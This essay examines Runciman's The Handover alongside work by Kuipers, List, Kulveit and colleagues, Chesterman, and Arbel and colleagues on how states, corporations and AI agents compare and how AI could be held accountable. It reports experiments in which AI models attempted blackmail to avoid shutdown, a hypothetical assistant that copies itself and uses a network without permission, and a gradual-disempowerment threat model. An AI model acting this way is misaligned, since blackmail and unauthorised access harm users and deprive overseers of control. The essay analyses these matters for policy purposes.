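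He wants those institutions to remain impersonal. He thinks personal politics is inefficient, corrupt and dangerous, and that the great merit of the American state is that presidents come and go. He considers Trump dangerous because Trump is making an impersonal machine personal.

This is hard to reconcile with the game of chicken, where the danger comes from removing people. Lewis brought up an old thought experiment in which a bodyguard carries the nuclear codes inside his heart, so that a president would have to kill him by hand before killing thousands at a distance. Runciman replied, "You think Donald Trump wouldn't do that?" A person in the process is a safeguard only if that person has scruples. The two positions are compatible if "impersonal" means that no individual can command the machine alone. A rule that several officials must consent to a launch is impersonal in this sense,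 and each of them can still refuse.

People also have to be able to delegate decisions without escaping blame for them. Donohoe quotes Runciman's view that the modern world depends on collective agencies that can "take decisions and carry responsibility for those decisions". Runciman warns that people who see only the resemblance between themselves and these agencies may fail to hold them responsible. In the Minab case, this would mean the United States answers for the strike as a state, and officers answer for how far they trusted Maven. Whoever cut the civilian-harm team would also have to answer for it, even if nobody in the chain knew about the school.

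Donohoe, who was running a government department, thought that the relationship between states, corporations and AI deserved longer treatment. He also thought that deliberative democracy, in which citizens discuss a question before deciding it, needed "more than a few paragraphs". Runciman has since returned to deliberative democracy in a September 2025 podcast episode on citizens' assemblies.

### Better answers and accountability

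In Eagleton's summary of the book, the choice of design involves a trade-off. States could give AI systems more political power and get "better answers" to policy questions, but with "worse accountability" and less humanity. Or they could involve the public more, which would make government more accountable and humane but its answers worse.

The trade is plausible for questions with a measurable answer, such as where to send ambulances. It is less convincing where people disagree about what they want. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that armed forces use targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether more strikes lead to victory. A government that took their output for a better answer would have replaced the question of how to win with the question of how to find more targets. At Minab, the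 United States seems to have got both a worse answer and worse accountability. Participation can also improve decisions, since outsiders often know things that the officials in charge do not.

Runciman uses the invasion of Iraq as an example. Eagleton notes that the British public rightly disbelieved the story about weapons of mass destruction. Runciman accepts this but says that crowds are not good at questions like what the wider consequences of the war would be. But the British government misjudged those consequences.

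Eagleton takes passages like this as the key to the book. He argues that its main purpose is to defend a liberal tradition in which people accept that their distance from power is for their own good, although it is presented as a work about AI. He cites Runciman's remarks that democracy must be "carefully managed" and that crowds can run riot, and quotes the line "We get to choose between an imperfect state or no state at all."

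In *Cyborgs Old & New*, his review for the Literary Review, Blake Smith comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. He says that states and corporations will be the best means of restraining AI, but that both are now using it in ways that undermine freedom, so people have to repair their relationship with states and corporations before they can live decently with AI. Smith thinks that frustrated voters are turning to charismatic populists and imperious technology bosses for a human touch, and he credits Runciman with rejecting both. He thinks an impersonal state protects the public from people who want to own it.

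Smith describes Runciman's fears more accurately. The warnings about Trump and the captured agencies concern powerful individuals at least as much as unruly crowds, and someone who wanted to keep the public at a distance would hardly worry about states and computers combining to exclude it. But Eagleton identifies a real gap in Runciman's remedies. If the only alternative to an imperfect state is no state, it is hard to see what redesign could achieve. Runciman presumably means that people can improve the state without ever making it identical with themselves. He would then have to say who gets to redesign it. The people already doing so include the officials who kept quiet about the AI-written text in a British law.

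## Where the comparison between institutions and AI holds and where it fails

Anyone redesigning institutions to control AI can learn from states and corporations only where AI systems resemble them. Others saw a resemblance before Runciman did. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers described corporations as intelligent agents in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), and put governments, unions and churches in the same category. The philosopher Christian List later examined what the parallel between organised groups and AI means for responsibility, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

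Kuipers argued that a corporation meets a standard AI textbook's definition of an agent, since it gathers information, makes plans and spends money to carry them out. He thought a large corporation was a different agent from even its most powerful member, citing Apple's firing of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. Runciman later made much the same point using Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI.

Kuipers also explains where some corporate goals come from. Corporations that run out of money disappear, so the survivors tend to be good at accumulating and protecting wealth, whether or not anybody intended this. He notes that a robot may or may not have a drive to survive.

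Kuipers thought the law alone could not make corporations behave well. People who treat others badly without breaking the law usually meet disapproval, and most of them feel shame or guilt. Corporations feel neither, so he hoped they could draw on the consciences of the people who work for them. He argued that American law leaves room for this, because directors may consider employees and the environment if they can justify it by the shareholders' long-term interests.

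List defines an agent more exactly, as something that represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on those goals in light of its beliefs. Economists explain what firms do by attributing beliefs and goals to them, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. List argues that if the best explanations need these attributions, we have a provisional reason to think they are true. He concludes that group agents are a special case of AI, running on "social" hardware instead of electronics. Runciman doesn't go that far, because he denies that Hobbes's state has any intelligence of its own.

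List uses the comparison to explain how a harm can be greater than the blame individuals deserve for it. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. List would hold the company itself responsible and penalise it through its assets or its licence to operate. He expects similar gaps in responsibility with AI, when the designers, owners and operators have all taken reasonable care and the system still does harm.

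An important difference, he says, is that a group can't change course unless something changes among its members, because what it thinks and does depends on what they think and do. An AI system's designers and operators only influence it from outside, much as parents influence a child who grows up and makes separate decisions. People who want to restrain a company can try to persuade or replace the people inside it, but an AI system may have no such people.

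List therefore wants regulators to allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have made them capable of moral reasoning or somebody has agreed to accept liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to him, argues that requiring moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult to build and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that transferring liability fills the gap only if there is an independent case for holding the group responsible. That is a fair point about blame, but an injured person mainly needs somebody who can pay, and an agreement made in advance can provide that.

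### Ten thousand agents and one company

In September 2026 AI agents worked on a mathematical problem on a scale that no organisation of people could easily match. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether they can break down at a singularity, a point where speeds become infinite (unrelated to Runciman's two Singularities). Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 autonomous agents, running on an unreleased OpenAI model, found such a singularity. According to The Next Web, the work began on 1 September and took 88 hours.

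That comes to 880,000 agent-hours. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to put in the same time, although an hour of an agent's work may be worth more or less than an hour of a mathematician's. A company that wanted 10,000 mathematicians would also have to find them, hire them and get them to cooperate, whereas OpenAI could run many agents on one model.

Runciman considers replicability the most important thing that modern states and corporations share with smart machines. But copying an institution is much harder than copying software. Kuipers observed that most of what a corporation knows is in the minds and skills of its members. Somebody who copies its charter gets none of that knowledge, which may be one reason countries that adopt successful institutions often fail to get the same results. A copy of an AI system has all the original's skills from the start. It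 also has the same flaws, so 10,000 copies may be worse at catching one another's mistakes than 10,000 people with different educations.

OpenAI chose the agents' problem and supplied the computing power, and its mathematicians directed the work. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports a later dispute over credit between the company and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who says that OpenAI took up his method after hearing about his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster directed his complaint at people and a corporation because the agents could not be held responsible. The episode supports Runciman's view that a clever machine gets much of its power from the organisation around it.

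The table compares the three kinds of agent as they stand in late 2026.

| | States | Corporations | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for people | Officials, soldiers and taxpayers | Staff, customers and owners | People build and supply them, but some work for days on their own |
| Speed | Often months or years to pass a law | Days to years for a big decision | Hours or days for some very large tasks |
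| Copying | Easy to imitate on paper, hard in practice | Easy to register, but skills and culture are hard to copy | Exact copies, limited mainly by computing power |
| Intelligence | Comes from members and the rules for combining their views | Comes from members and the rules for combining their views | Belongs to the system, and exceeds the best people's in some fields |
| Opacity | Secretive and complex, but inquiries can question officials | Secretive and complex, but courts can question staff | Often hard to explain, even for the developers |
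| Can people sue it? | Yes, within limits that states largely set themselves | Yes, in its own name | No, they have to sue a person or an organisation |
| Can anyone punish it? | Other states can impose sanctions, and voters can remove a government | Courts and regulators can impose fines or withdraw licences | Developers can retrain it, but the law has no penalty for it |
| Can anyone shut it down? | Rarely, and usually through war or break-up | Courts can dissolve it, and creditors can bankrupt it | Its operator can, but not if other people hold copies |

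The usual ways of correcting institutions are less reliable for AI systems because AI systems act so quickly. Elections and court cases can restrain a government or a company partly because its projects take long enough for people to object. The Navier–Stokes project, by contrast, was over in less than four days. The experience of regulating companies is still useful, but mostly the experience with measures that apply in advance, such as licences and safety tests.

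The comparison has weakened most on intelligence. In 2012 Kuipers thought that individual people had far more imagination than either corporations or computers, and that companies depended on them for it. That was reasonable then, but the Navier–Stokes proof shows that it no longer holds for some of the hardest work in mathematics. Smith credits *The Handover* with making AI look less radically new, and the book does so convincingly on organisation and blame. But Runciman's state can do its job without being cleverer than its members, so its history provides little guidance on controlling something cleverer than people.

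Institutions and AI are more alike in their opacity. Runciman told Helen Lewis that everyone has left a meeting wondering how it reached its decision. Landymore (2026) reported on the technology news site Futurism that mathematicians were still working through a nearly incomprehensible proof two weeks after the announcement. But they had good reason to believe it, because Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, had confirmed every step.

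People can rely on a result they don't understand if they have an independent way to check it, as investors rely on audited accounts without having followed every transaction. This works well in mathematics because mathematicians can state exactly what a correct proof must show. Nobody can state exactly what makes a budget fair or a war justified, so people still need reasons for those decisions and somebody they can question about them.

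### When institutions no longer need people

Runciman fears that thinking machines may let states and corporations escape "their human origins and make-up". Kulveit and colleagues base their whole argument on that possibility, which is the main reason not to take much comfort from the history of institutions.

They begin by asking why institutions have served people as well as they have. People control institutions partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because institutions can't function without them. A state that depends on its workers' taxes has a reason to educate them. It also needs soldiers and police, who may refuse an order, and officials, who can apply a harsh rule leniently. Companies need staff and customers, and most customers have money because they work. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national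 output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output.

AI could gradually remove these needs. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper and faster AI agents puts pressure on its rivals to do the same. A state could come to rely on taxes from AI companies and keep order with machines. Institutions could drift away from what most people want without anyone planning it, even if every AI system does what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems is not enough.

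Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would not solve the problem either, because citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

The paper's historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income. Because these states don't need to tax their citizens heavily, they depend on them less and can more easily ignore them. They can also buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. This evidence is suggestive, but there are exceptions. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners in many countries do no paid work but still do well from governments because they vote. Votes and laws can evidently protect people whose labour the state doesn't need.

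Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers, and that the officials and police who uphold their rights are also people. Every state so far has depended on large numbers of people, so there is no historical evidence of how well votes and laws would protect people in a state that didn't.

In 2012, Kuipers imagined the extreme case of a corporation, perhaps in finance, with no human workers or even shareholders. His own remedy relies on people's consciences, so it would fail there. Fines and court orders could still work if people were able to enforce them. These older controls remain worth having, but institutions' need for people has always backed them up. Designers would now have to preserve some of that need deliberately, for instance by requiring human consent for certain decisions. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions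 AI systems make, which would at least show how far AI had taken over from people.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. AI has kept improving since Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025, but its abilities alone don't determine what institutions let it do. A proof in fluid dynamics, for example, doesn't show that a government can do without its civil servants.

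Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi have a more basic objection. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they deny that AI holds out the promise of a "truly post-human bureaucracy". They think it is a category error to see large language models as self-motivated agents in the making. They call the models social technologies, which reorganise relations among people as markets and bureaucracies do. Somebody who asks a model a question is also dealing indirectly with the many people who wrote the text it learned from.

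Like Runciman, Farrell and Shalizi compare AI with bureaucracy, and they think the Singularity began two centuries ago, with the Industrial Revolution. But Runciman groups states, corporations and AI systems together as agents, while they group bureaucracies, markets and AI as means by which people affect one another.

The Navier–Stokes case gives some support to both views. The quarrel over credit is about which people's ideas went into a machine's result, a question that Farrell and Shalizi's account encourages. But it is hard to describe what the 10,000 systems did for 88 hours without calling them agents, at least in the AI researchers' sense. OpenAI gave them their goal, so the proof does not show that they had motives of their own.

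Gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI systems to have agency, because a ministry that replaces its clerks with software stops needing clerks either way. The software would still depend on the people who wrote its training data, but their work is already done, and they can't refuse an order as a clerk can. Farrell and Shalizi are right that human beings would remain somewhere in such a bureaucracy, but that would not give the public much influence over it.

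### Should AI have a corporate form?

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, argues in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) that the corporation is mostly not a good legal model for AI. States could make AI systems legal persons, as they have done with temples in India and a river in New Zealand. But he thinks the analogy with corporations fails, because corporations consist of people and investigators can ultimately trace their decisions to people, whereas AI systems are artefacts whose behaviour even their makers may not understand.

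Chesterman worries that legal personality would let the makers of AI systems avoid liability. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim damages from the car, which owns nothing. He would rather require traceable code, strict duties of oversight and money set aside for possible harm.

Runciman makes corporate decisions sound easier to trace than they are. The ferry disaster shows that an inquiry can identify everyone involved and still not find enough individual blame, and the discursive dilemma shows that a board can reach a decision most of its members oppose. But he is right to worry about people hiding their responsibility. Kuipers noted that people already do this by setting up dummy corporations.

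In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) start from the practical problem that a court may not be able to tell which AI system caused the harm. They imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in other companies' systems. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to owning the one that approved the connection.

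An "A-corp" is a proposed type of company that people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued, and each of its actions would need a digital certificate linking it to identifiable owners. The AI managers would need money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would have a reason to guard the company's assets, delegate only to systems that shared those goals, and avoid harms that might lead to expensive damages. A-corps that did these things badly would run out of resources and close.

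Arbel and colleagues think holding the owners liable is not enough, since owners can't watch everything their agents do. They compare relying on owner liability alone to a law under which a Wal-Mart employee who committed murder could never go to prison and only Wal-Mart could be made to pay. They also cite experiments in which AI models, under certain conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. A system that will do that is pursuing a goal, and they hope the law can use that goal to influence it.

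The two proposals are closer than they look. Chesterman would accept corporate structures for AI if they proved necessary, as long as any limits on liability were transparent. An A-corp would have human owners, who could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. The remaining dispute is whether a penalty aimed at an AI system would change its behaviour.

It could do so only if the A-corp had enough to lose. An owner could start one with little money, take out the profits and let it fail. The victim would then be no better off than the pedestrian with a claim against a car. Compulsory insurance or a minimum level of capital would deal with this better than a certificate.

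Kuipers's point about survival is also a problem for the proposal. If A-corps that lose their resources close, the ones that last will be good at acquiring and keeping resources, a tendency that AI safety researchers generally regard as dangerous. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the tendency would also give courts leverage. It would, but the arrangement might strengthen the tendency it relies on. The requirement to identify an owner does not carry this risk, and it would be useful even if no AI system ever became a legal person, because a court has to know whom to summon.
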